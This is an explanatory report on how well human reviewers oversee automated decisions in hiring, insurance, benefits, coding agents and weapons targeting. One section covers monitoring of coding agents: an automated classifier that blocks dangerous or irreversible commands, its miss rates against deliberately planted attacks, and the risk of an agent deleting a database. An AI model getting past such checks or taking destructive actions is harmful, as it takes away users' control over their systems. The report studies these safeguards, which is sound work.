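**Timing** can prove that a review did not happen, since nobody reads a 40-page file in four seconds. But a long review isn't necessarily a good one. Benk and Miller's participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds when they had a simple recommendation, but the slower decisions were not significantly more accurate. Averages can also mislead. A manager who spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and four seconds on each of 480 red ones averages 28 seconds per candidate, even though 96% of the candidates got almost no attention. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a file open while they do something else.

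**Agreement between reviewers** shows whether they apply the same standard, but two people who approve 95% of outputs at random will agree about 90% of the time. Reviewers can also share a blind spot. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells, which made up only 10% of the images. Individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven people missed more. If each person has only a 40% chance of spotting an error, a majority of three will spot it 35% of the time. Frequent disagreement is more informative because it means someone is wrong or the rules are unclear, but reviewers can easily remove it by conferring.

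**The override rate** is the easiest figure for managers to report, but it proves little by itself. In the example with 4% false alarms, reviewers overrode 5.7% of outputs. Overriding the same share at random would correct about 17 errors but make 551 correct outputs wrong, leaving 834 errors. A perfect reviewer would override only 3%. Colorado lets employers cite decisions that departed from the output as evidence that a human decided, but such departures don't show that the decisions were good.

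A very low override rate is equally ambiguous, since it can result from an excellent system or from reviewers who never check its outputs. Data Protection Report (2019) summarised the UK regulator's 2019 advice that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, so routine agreement alone was not enough. A target for overrides would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing cases where little is at stake.

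The override rate is more useful as a warning sign. If it halves in the month when caseloads double, someone should find out why. The ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reviewer's reasons, and an investigator can start with those records. The log should record agreements in as much detail, because the errors that reviewers missed are among those cases.

### When there is no agreed right answer

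All these calculations assume that someone can establish which outputs were wrong. A missing income record is an error by any standard, but people can disagree in good faith about whether a ranking is fair. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet the requirements. A reviewer who advances only those 100 treats everyone qualified alike, but advances men at one and a half times the rate of women. To make the rates equal, the reviewer would have to reject qualified men or advance unqualified women.

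*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Testing whether reviewers catch unfair outputs requires a standard of fairness. An employer could decide, for example, that a career break must not lower an applicant's score, and then plant outputs that break this rule. The hit rate would show whether reviewers enforce the rule, but not whether the rule is fair.

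The employer can run some tests of fairness without knowing which applicants deserve an interview. For example, it can create pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender and send the two versions to different reviewers. Suppose that over 200 pairs, reviewers override a low score for 30% of the men and 18% of the women. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the reviewers are treating men and women differently. Equal rates would not prove the process fair, since the job requirements could still exclude people for no good reason.

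For judgements that depend on experience, such as whether an applicant had a good enough reason for missing a deadline, the agency can ask five caseworkers to decide independently. If they all agree, it can reasonably use their answer to score the reviewers. If they split three to two, it should not count either answer as an error. It should report how often this happens, because a hit rate based only on the clear cases doesn't measure how reviewers handle the contested ones. If the panel splits on a third of the files, the agency probably needs a clearer rule on deadlines before it can test how well anyone applies it.

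## Giving notice, reasons, records and an appeal

If reviewers catch 60% of a system's errors, the other 40% reach the people the decisions are about, who are often well placed to notice them. An applicant knows where she worked last year, even if the employer's records are wrong. To use that knowledge, she needs to know that a system assessed her, what counted against her and who can change the result.

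Suppose Dana, who lives in Denver, applies for a job as a dispatcher. The employer wants twelve months of relevant experience, and she has fourteen. But the employer's software misses a job on the second page of her CV, records only four months and ranks her too low for an interview. A recruiter glances at the ranking and rejects her. Dana could prove the mistake with a letter from her old employer, but she doesn't yet know the software made one.

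### Notice before the decision

Colorado requires the employer to give clear and conspicuous notice that it uses such a tool, with instructions for finding out more. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a prominent public notice is enough if people can easily see it where they deal with the employer. Dana would then know about the software, but she could do little in response except perhaps simplify the layout of her CV.

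California requires the business to give people notice no later than when it collects their information. The notice must describe the kinds of information that affect the output, how the business uses the output and what part a human plays. If people have a right to opt out, it must also explain how to do so and how the business would then make the decision. This notice is more useful because people can act on it before the decision.

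Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Because the duty covers systems that only assist, a deployer can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer, as it might try to do under the GDPR.

### Reasons the applicant can check

After an adverse decision, a Colorado deployer has 30 days to explain the decision, the tool's role in it and the person's rights. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, went into detail. The Attorney General revised the rules before adopting them in November, so deployers need to check the final wording, but the draft is a good guide to what a useful letter contains:

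- the role of the tool and of any human, for example that the employer gave the software's score the same weight as the interviewers' scores;
- the principal reasons, stated specifically;
- any score or inference about the person that was a principal reason, and the data behind it;
- any fact that led to automatic refusal;
- any missing information that the deployer would need to make a decision.

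Under the draft, a deployer would break the law if it could not explain how the tool had influenced the decision. An employer therefore couldn't excuse a vague letter by pointing out that its supplier's model is opaque.

The draft rejected "internal standards or policies" as a reason but accepted "credit score and length of employment", which may still be too vague. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, contrasts telling a job applicant that the reason was "employment information" with telling them that they had four recorded months of relevant experience against a criterion of twelve. With the second explanation, the applicant can question the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or its conclusion. "Length of employment" would tell Dana which part of the application to think about, but not that the software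 had missed a job.

A reason is therefore usable if it gives the recorded value and the standard the employer compared it with. Thornhill also separates the factors that produced a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. Dana's employer should be able to state both that the software counted four months and that the recruiter rejected everyone below a certain rank.

### What the EU Court requires of an explanation

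The main European ruling on explanations arose from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that an Austrian court found the agency in breach of the GDPR because it had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least had not adequately explained why it could not.

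It was still unclear what the agency had to hand over. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) reports that the City Council of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the order. An Austrian court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the customer was entitled to know.

The Court ruled in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment makes this more concrete:

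1. The deployer must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the particular result.
2. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard.
3. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

In Dana's case, the third kind of explanation might read: "We recorded four months of relevant experience. With twelve, you would have had an interview." She would see the mistake at once. Such a statement is less useful when a model combines 50 factors, because many different changes could have reversed the result and the deployer chooses which one to mention. The deployer could truthfully tell an applicant that she needed a higher salary without revealing that her postcode lowered her score.

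#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its logic was a trade secret. The Court accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, but did not let the company alone decide what to withhold. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Lawyers Week reports that national law may not automatically deny access that would compromise a trade secret.

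This procedure protects both sides, but few people will go through it over a €10 phone contract. Deployers can usually avoid the conflict. For example, an employer can disclose that it recorded four months and wanted twelve, without revealing how its model weighs 50 other factors.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in the Dun & Bradstreet case applies to solely automated decisions. A finalist whom a manager interviewed properly cannot rely on it, even if a score influenced the manager. Article 86 of the AI Act covers that finalist too. It applies when:

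- a deployer takes a decision on the basis of output from a listed high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. EU and national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

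Article 86 may give a finalist less insight into the model than the Dun & Bradstreet judgment gives someone rejected by a machine. It requires the deployer to explain the system's role, but it doesn't mention the system's logic or include a right to have the decision reconsidered. Because it depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little effect before the high-risk rules apply to listed systems on 2 December 2027.

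### Correcting the data

Once Dana suspects a mistake, she can ask for the data. Under the adopted Colorado rules, the employer has 15 days to answer a request for further information, according to Staney. She can also have factually incorrect or materially inaccurate data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Dana can therefore correct "four months", but not the prediction "unlikely to succeed in this role", even if it is based entirely on that error.

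The August draft dealt with this by linking correction to reconsideration. If Dana corrected her data and asked for reconsideration, the employer would have to repeat the whole decision process with the correct data and send her the result. Where possible, it would also have to suspend the rejection while it made the correction.

The draft also addressed errors that are hard to disprove. If a deployer got the information from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's statement that it was wrong would be enough. This matters for an applicant whose file contains a namesake's debts, because it is hard to provide documents showing that one never owed a debt.

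#### How far back to trace an error

Businesses objected to how much tracing the October draft would have required. Deployers would have had to name each source of personal data, including brokers further up the chain. They would also have had 15 days to list every third party that held data outside their possession or control. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked Colorado to accept categories such as "public records" and to limit the duty to the source that supplied the deployer directly. The Chamber also wanted deployers to disclose the categories of data behind a score rather than the score itself, because people could use scores to work out a company's fraud or credit model.

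Categories are too vague for someone who has to correct the data, because "public records" doesn't identify which court to write to. Naming only the direct supplier is a more reasonable compromise, since an employer may have no contract with the supplier's sources. But if the source still has the wrong entry, the next update may restore the error. The Chamber's worry about scores is strongest for fraud detection, where someone could submit many slightly different applications to see what changes. It is weak when an applicant wants to see one score after one rejection.

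### Reconsideration by someone who can change the result

When the data is correct but the decision is still wrong, Colorado allows people to request "meaningful human review". Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) summarises the statute as requiring a reviewer who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision, is trained for the task, considers relevant available evidence and does not simply default to the system's output. The Chamber described the statute as requiring only a trained person with authority to override, omitting the duties to consider evidence and form an independent view.

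The August draft added that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers could not steer the reviewer or retaliate. The reply had to give reasons specific to the evidence rather than repeat a general explanation of how the tool works.

What the reviewer examines depends on what may have gone wrong. The draft gives two examples at opposite ends:

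- A landlord refuses to renew a lease because a tool predicts that the tenant won't pay. The tenant's record lists rule violations but omits that an investigation cleared her of some of them. Checking the tool would achieve nothing, because it never had that information. The reviewer has to read her evidence.
- A shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. The review can end there.

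The second review only confirms that a machine followed its rule. That may be acceptable for a store card, but for a lease it would deprive the tenant of the only check that could help her.

Colorado requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the statute does not define. The draft listed factors such as the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the deployer's size, and it put the burden of proof on the deployer. It presumed that review was reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The draft's examples of such needs include housing, but an employer could argue that one dispatcher's job does not qualify.

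#### No AI in the review

Staney quotes the adopted rules as saying that AI "may not assist" in the review. If Dana's reviewer read an AI summary of her CV, the summary might leave out the same job as before. Such a rule would clearly not allow Nevada's planned tool, which recommends how to decide appeals over unemployment benefits.

The ban forces reviewers to read long files unaided, and it may also exclude harmless help such as machine translation. It need not stop an employer from rerunning its ranking with Dana's corrected data. Under the August draft, which contained the same ban, repeating the process was a possible remedy, so the ban concerned help with the reviewer's judgement.

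#### Ninety days

The deployer must confirm receipt of a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days of the request. An employer that uses all the time allowed could send Dana's rejection letter on day 30. If she asks for more information that day, she may get it on day 45. If she then asks for a review, the answer may come on day 90, when someone else has probably had the job for weeks.

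The August draft would have required deployers to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible. A landlord can let a tenant stay for another six weeks, but an employer can rarely keep a post open for three months. It could instead send its reasons with the rejection, answer simple factual corrections within days, and offer successful appellants an interview for the next vacancy. The deadlines are maximums, and nothing stops an employer from being faster. (The pause in enforcement lasts until two weeks after a federal judge rules in a challenge to the law by the AI company xAI.)

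After Dana wins, the employer should still correct the record with everyone who received it, tell the supplier about the fault and search for other applicants whose CVs ran to a second page. The software has probably misread some of those CVs too, and the applicants may never complain.

### California's choice: opt-out or appeal

California lets a business choose between two safeguards. The business can let people opt out of the automated system and have their case decided another way, or it can let them appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision.

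An opt-out protects people who would never discover an error, because no automated decision takes place. But they have to choose before they know whether the system will treat them badly, and an applicant may fear that the alternative is slower or that opting out looks suspicious. The business also has to maintain a working alternative. An appeal process is cheaper to run because only dissatisfied people use it, but they need to know that something went wrong. California helps somewhat by giving them a right to learn how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output.

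Dana might get neither safeguard in California, because the state exempts some hiring tools that work as intended. A tool that skips second pages arguably does not work as intended, but an applicant without an appeal would struggle to find that out.

### A log that lets someone reconstruct the decision

An appeal can fail simply because nobody can establish what happened. The employer may have updated its software since, the recruiter may have left, and the only record may be the word "rejected". For each decision, a useful log contains seven things:

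| What to record | In Dana's case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Her CV as sent, and the data the software extracted | Whether the software misread it |
| System version | Model, settings and cut-off on that day | Whether a later update would change the result |
| Output | Four months' experience; rank 212 of 500 | What the system recommended |
| What the reviewer saw | The ranked list; CV not opened | Whether the recruiter could have noticed the mistake |
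| Time spent | Four seconds | Whether a review was possible |
| Action | Agreed with the ranking | Who had the last word |
| Reason | "Insufficient experience" | Whether the recruiter relied on the CV or only on the output |

The first row needs both the CV and the data extracted from it. If the employer stored only the extracted data, the decision would look correct in its log, for an applicant with four months' experience. An investigator who had only the CV would see that the ranking was wrong but not why.

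The employer should store the system's output, because running the software again may not reproduce it. Many AI systems give different answers to the same input, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. For a general-purpose model, the employer should also keep the instructions it gave the model, since rewording them slightly can change a ranking.

The recruiter should write the reason when making the decision. A reason written three months later, after a complaint, may be a justification that nobody had in mind at the time. The employer also needs a separate record of the appeal, for which the August draft listed the reviewer's identity, authority and training; the times; the evidence available; the result; and a written justification.

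The employer must also keep the log long enough. According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, Colorado requires deployers to keep records for at least three years. The AI Act's minimum for a deployer's automatic logs is six months, which may be too short for someone who learns of a pattern from a news report a year later. Keeping everything for years is also risky because the log contains sensitive data about people the employer never hired, so the employer should restrict access to the log and delete it on schedule.

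### Are appeals enough? The health insurance cases

Dana's chances depend on her making an appeal at all. American health insurance shows what can happen when most people don't.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for almost a year of further care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

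The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) describes the plaintiffs' main allegation, that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that the company knew this. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, also describes internal documents from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. They set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

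UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit. It says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which the company bases on the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. If the documents are accurate, the target makes this reply less convincing, because staff who face discipline for departing from a prediction have little freedom to treat it as a guide.

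In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. The court also allowed plaintiffs to sue even if they had not gone through every level of appeal. By late September 2026, UnitedHealth had been forced to hand over internal information, according to Potter, but the court had not decided whether the allegations were true. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool.

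#### What appeal figures can prove

The "90% error rate" often reported for the tool doesn't measure how often it is wrong, because it covers only the denials that patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some also win because they send in new documents, so the original decision may have been reasonable on the information available.

Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal reveals a wrong denial and every failed one a correct denial, the share of all denials that are wrong lies between

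*a* × *s* and *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*).

The figures in the complaint put the tool's error rate anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%, so the appeals are almost useless for estimating it.

Potter also cites data on all Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide public health cover, mainly to older Americans. In 2023 these plans refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The same formula gives a range from about 10% to 98%. That is still very wide, but even the lower end represents more than 300,000 refusals.

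To narrow the range, someone has to examine cases from the other 2.8 million. A regulator could have independent doctors decide a random sample of 400 afresh. If they found that a quarter of the refusals were wrong, that would suggest that about 700,000 requests had been wrongly refused and never appealed.

Low appeal rates also give an insurer less reason to improve its decisions. By the complaint's figures, an insurer that refuses 1,000 patients will on average have to pay for about two of them after appeals, however bad the other decisions were. Patients in rehabilitation are often old and ill, and an appeal that takes weeks is of little use to someone who must leave the nursing home within days or pay for the bed.

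A right of appeal is therefore necessary, but it can't be the main safeguard when few people use it. An insurer can make appeals easier and continue care while it considers them, but it should also review serious refusals before they take effect, even if the patient doesn't ask.

#### Reserving denials to clinicians

California requires a review of this kind. Its Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may use AI, but the tool must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data, so a prediction based only on data from six million other patients would not meet the standard.

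The law would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law largely governs Medicare Advantage. Under similar federal guidance from February 2024, a plan may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

Requiring a doctor to make the decision doesn't guarantee that the doctor reads the claim. Potter describes a separate suit against the insurer Cigna over a system called PxDx, which allegedly let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, doctors made every decision without giving any patient a medical judgement. Reserving denials to clinicians works only if someone can check what the clinician opened and how long they spent on it, so a health insurer needs much the same log as Dana's employer.

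## Overseeing decisions too fast or too many to review one by one

If Cigna's doctors did deny claims at about one a second, a log would prove that nobody read the claims, but keeping one wouldn't give the doctors time to read them. An organisation with more decisions than its reviewers can read can hire more people, make fewer decisions, or stop having a human look at every case. Sometimes only the last option is possible, as with a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to act before the driver could approve it.

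### Four substitutes for reviewing every case

Humans can still control such a system in four main ways, and deployers often combine them.

| Substitute | Example at a benefits agency | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the rule | Staff approve the criteria and test results, and the system decides | Protection in cases nobody foresaw |
| Review flagged or irreversible actions | A person reviews every proposal to stop rent support | Errors that raise no flag |
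| Check a random sample | Staff recheck 2% of decisions | Protection for nearly everyone outside the sample |
| Allow time to cancel | Letters go out after 48 hours unless someone stops them | Evidence that anyone looked |

**Approving the rule** means judging whether the limits on future decisions are right, rather than whether one decision was acceptable. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight. For example, a person can't veto an emergency stop in time but can set the brake's sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as oversight only if the person can inspect the results and revise the rule, so approving a system once, when buying it, doesn't qualify.

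Approval also means less when nobody can read the rule. An official can understand "refuse anyone who earns more than €2,000 a month" and think of people it would treat unfairly. When a model has learned its criteria from data, the official can approve only its test results and the limits on what it may do.

**Reviewing only some actions** works if the deployer can recognise the dangerous ones in advance. Choosing which actions to review by their consequences for the person affected is safer than relying on the system's uncertainty estimates, because an error made with high confidence may not trigger an alert.

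**Time to cancel** fails less visibly than required approval, although the two are on neighbouring levels of a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if a human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes it in time. When reviewers fall behind at level 5, a backlog builds up and managers notice, whereas at level 6 the letters still go out on time and nothing looks wrong. The agency could give the affected person, who has the most reason to read the letter, the same 48 hours, or preferably two weeks.

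None of the four has a human review every decision, so in the EU and the UK, decisions that nobody reviewed still count as solely automated, even if a committee approved the rule behind them.

### What a 2% sample can find

Suppose the benefits agency rechecks each decision with a probability of 2%, and a fault affects 100 people. The chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. The chance that it includes at least one is therefore about 87%. In general, for a sampling rate *p* and *k* faulty decisions, it is

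1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A reviewer may miss the fault in a decision sampled for review. If 2% of decisions are sampled and reviewers notice the fault 60% of the time, a faulty decision has a 1.2% chance of being caught.

| Faulty decisions | Chance that the sample includes one | Chance that someone notices one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 64% | 45% |
| 100 | 87% | 70% |
| 200 | 98% | 91% |

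Sampling therefore finds common faults well but often misses rare ones. It will probably miss a fault that affects only ten applicants with an unusual kind of pension. The agency can sample small groups more heavily if it knows which groups to worry about.

Sampling helps few people directly, even when it finds the fault. On average, the sample includes two of the 100 faulty decisions, and the other 98 take effect unchecked. If the fault affects five people a day, it will affect an average of 50 people over ten days before one of their cases is sampled. If the checker notices only 60% of faulty decisions, the averages rise to 83 people and about 17 days before the fault is found. Raising the sampling rate to 3% increases the chance of including at least one of the 100 from 87% to 95%, but still leaves out 97 people on average.

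Sampling protects more people if it happens before the decisions take effect. Baum and Laux's test is whether a human can still act before then, however long the review takes. If an agency holds a day's refusals overnight and checks a sample in the morning, it can still stop the whole batch.

### When AI agents ask for permission

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Even a small decision along the way may have real effects, because a single command can delete a database. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

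Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure doesn't show how many they approve without reading, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

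Anthropic also commissioned an experiment similar to the seeded-error tests described earlier. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They rejected about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, software that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

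The human testers added little to what the classifier caught. They stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, and they approved 800 that it blocked. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 and missed 110, compared with 937 stopped by the classifier alone.

The experiment probably somewhat understates people's performance, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it says business customers who use the automated check ship about 25% more code changes. The hit rates come without matching false-alarm rates, so they don't show how often the classifier blocks harmless work. But these objections can't fully explain a gap of 75 percentage points, and the decline during a session fits other research on attention.

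#### What replaced the prompts

Users who tired of the prompts previously had two main alternatives. They could run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage, but they had to configure each new capability. Or they could skip all permissions, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a third option in March, and in August the company began to make it the default. It combines several of the substitutes:

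- The classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.
- Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, are on a list that the classifier should never approve. Organisations can add their own rules to it.
- After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.
- People often review the finished work. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, let agents run overnight and read the proposed code changes in the morning.

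Reviewing finished work is a good use of people's attention as long as the steps along the way do no harm. If an agent deletes a database overnight, reading its code in the morning won't restore the data. The classifier has to prevent such deletions, and it still misses some dangerous commands. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, improvements cut the classifier's miss rate on deliberately planted attacks from 12% to 7%.

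Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automated check for all his own coding but goes back to approving each action when the work touches other teams. Because these requests are few and their stakes are obvious, he is more likely to read them properly than someone on their 50th prompt of the day.

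Users now exercise their final say mostly by accepting a rule that the developer wrote. A firm that leaves the default rule in place without reading it has not meaningfully approved it. The firm should at least decide which actions its agents may never take, and test the classifier on the firm's own examples.

### Human judgment and control over weapons

Armed forces faced this problem long before coding agents existed. A ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile, so a sailor can't approve every shot.

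The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive allows such weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. The exceptions include some defensive weapons under human supervision.

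The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and American diplomats have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander can therefore exercise judgment by deciding where to switch the gun on, for how long and against what kind of object, which amounts to approving a rule. Software that only proposes targets for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, so the special approval process doesn't cover it, even if people accept the proposals within seconds.

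Many campaigners and governments prefer the term "meaningful human control". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

1. **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the presence of children is a reason not to fire, the system must hold fire when children are there. The "system" includes the people and procedures as well as the machine.
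2. **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

On this account, a person who presses a button for every shot may still lack meaningful control, for example because the screen shows false information, and a system may be under meaningful control even though nobody approves each shot. The theory explains why approval alone isn't enough, but it is hard to turn into a test. An inspector can count approvals, but to check the tracking condition, they must judge which reasons matter and how the system would behave in situations that have not arisen.

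### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, estimates that at least 157 people died, most of them children. Iranian state media gave higher figures.

In the war on Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence data and helps plan strikes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that senior officials said it helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in a month.

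#### Official findings

The fullest published findings come from a UN fact-finding mission that reported in September 2026. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile meant for the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

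*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as finding recklessness, based on a failure to verify the target that went "beyond mere negligence". The mission did not conclude that anyone knew the building was a school. Its report is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it.

The Pentagon carried out its own investigation but had not published the results by 26 November. The findings reached US Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official blamed the delay since then on the need to examine failures that went back years. In May the head of Central Command said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran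 school strike*).

#### What unnamed sources say

Everything known about the part AI played comes from people who spoke to reporters, mostly without giving their names, and from the companies.

In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the deadly school strike in Iran and that human error was more probable. They said that Anthropic's model Claude, which worked with Maven, identified points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources also blamed people, and that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

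Later reports describe how the information failed to reach those who needed it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because computer systems were not connected. CNN's sources described a worse failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, including alerts in the targeting platform itself, were ignored for "expediency".

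Bloomberg reported in September that the unreleased Pentagon review also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and reliance on Maven, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The headline overstates the evidence, since the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, but his belief is not a finding.

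Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. A supplier can't vouch for the human review if it doesn't know what its model did.

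#### What a human decision would have been worth

The accounts that blame people and those that blame reliance on AI may both be right. A planner who accepts a recommendation without checking the date of the imagery has made a human error that the software made easier. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that asking whether an AI misidentified the school is too narrow. Even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence, it can amplify such failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers exercise judgment.

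If Petraeus is right, a person approved the strike. But if that person saw only the site's old classification, the approval could not have protected the children, and the tracking condition failed. The most important fact had been in a database for years, but the people and software choosing targets did not respond to it.

Who is responsible for the strike depends on which report is accurate. If the note was lost between two systems, responsibility is spread over many people and years. If someone saw the alerts and skipped verification to save time, the strike can be traced to a person who knew the risk. The unpublished investigation may well settle this, but outsiders can't judge who should answer for the strike until the Pentagon releases it.

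### Is case-by-case review obsolete?

People who face hundreds of similar requests soon stop reading them. In an experiment with coding agents, an automated check caught over six times as many dangerous commands as human reviewers did. Baum and Laux suggest that agents may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for humans to correct them as they go, but that setting limits in advance may still work. If so, requiring a human signature for every action would add little safety.

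The opposing view is that nobody should delegate a decision to a machine if nobody can review it. Its defenders can point to Minab. They can also argue that limits written in advance cover only the situations someone thought of, whereas a person looking at the case might notice something they missed, such as a playground.

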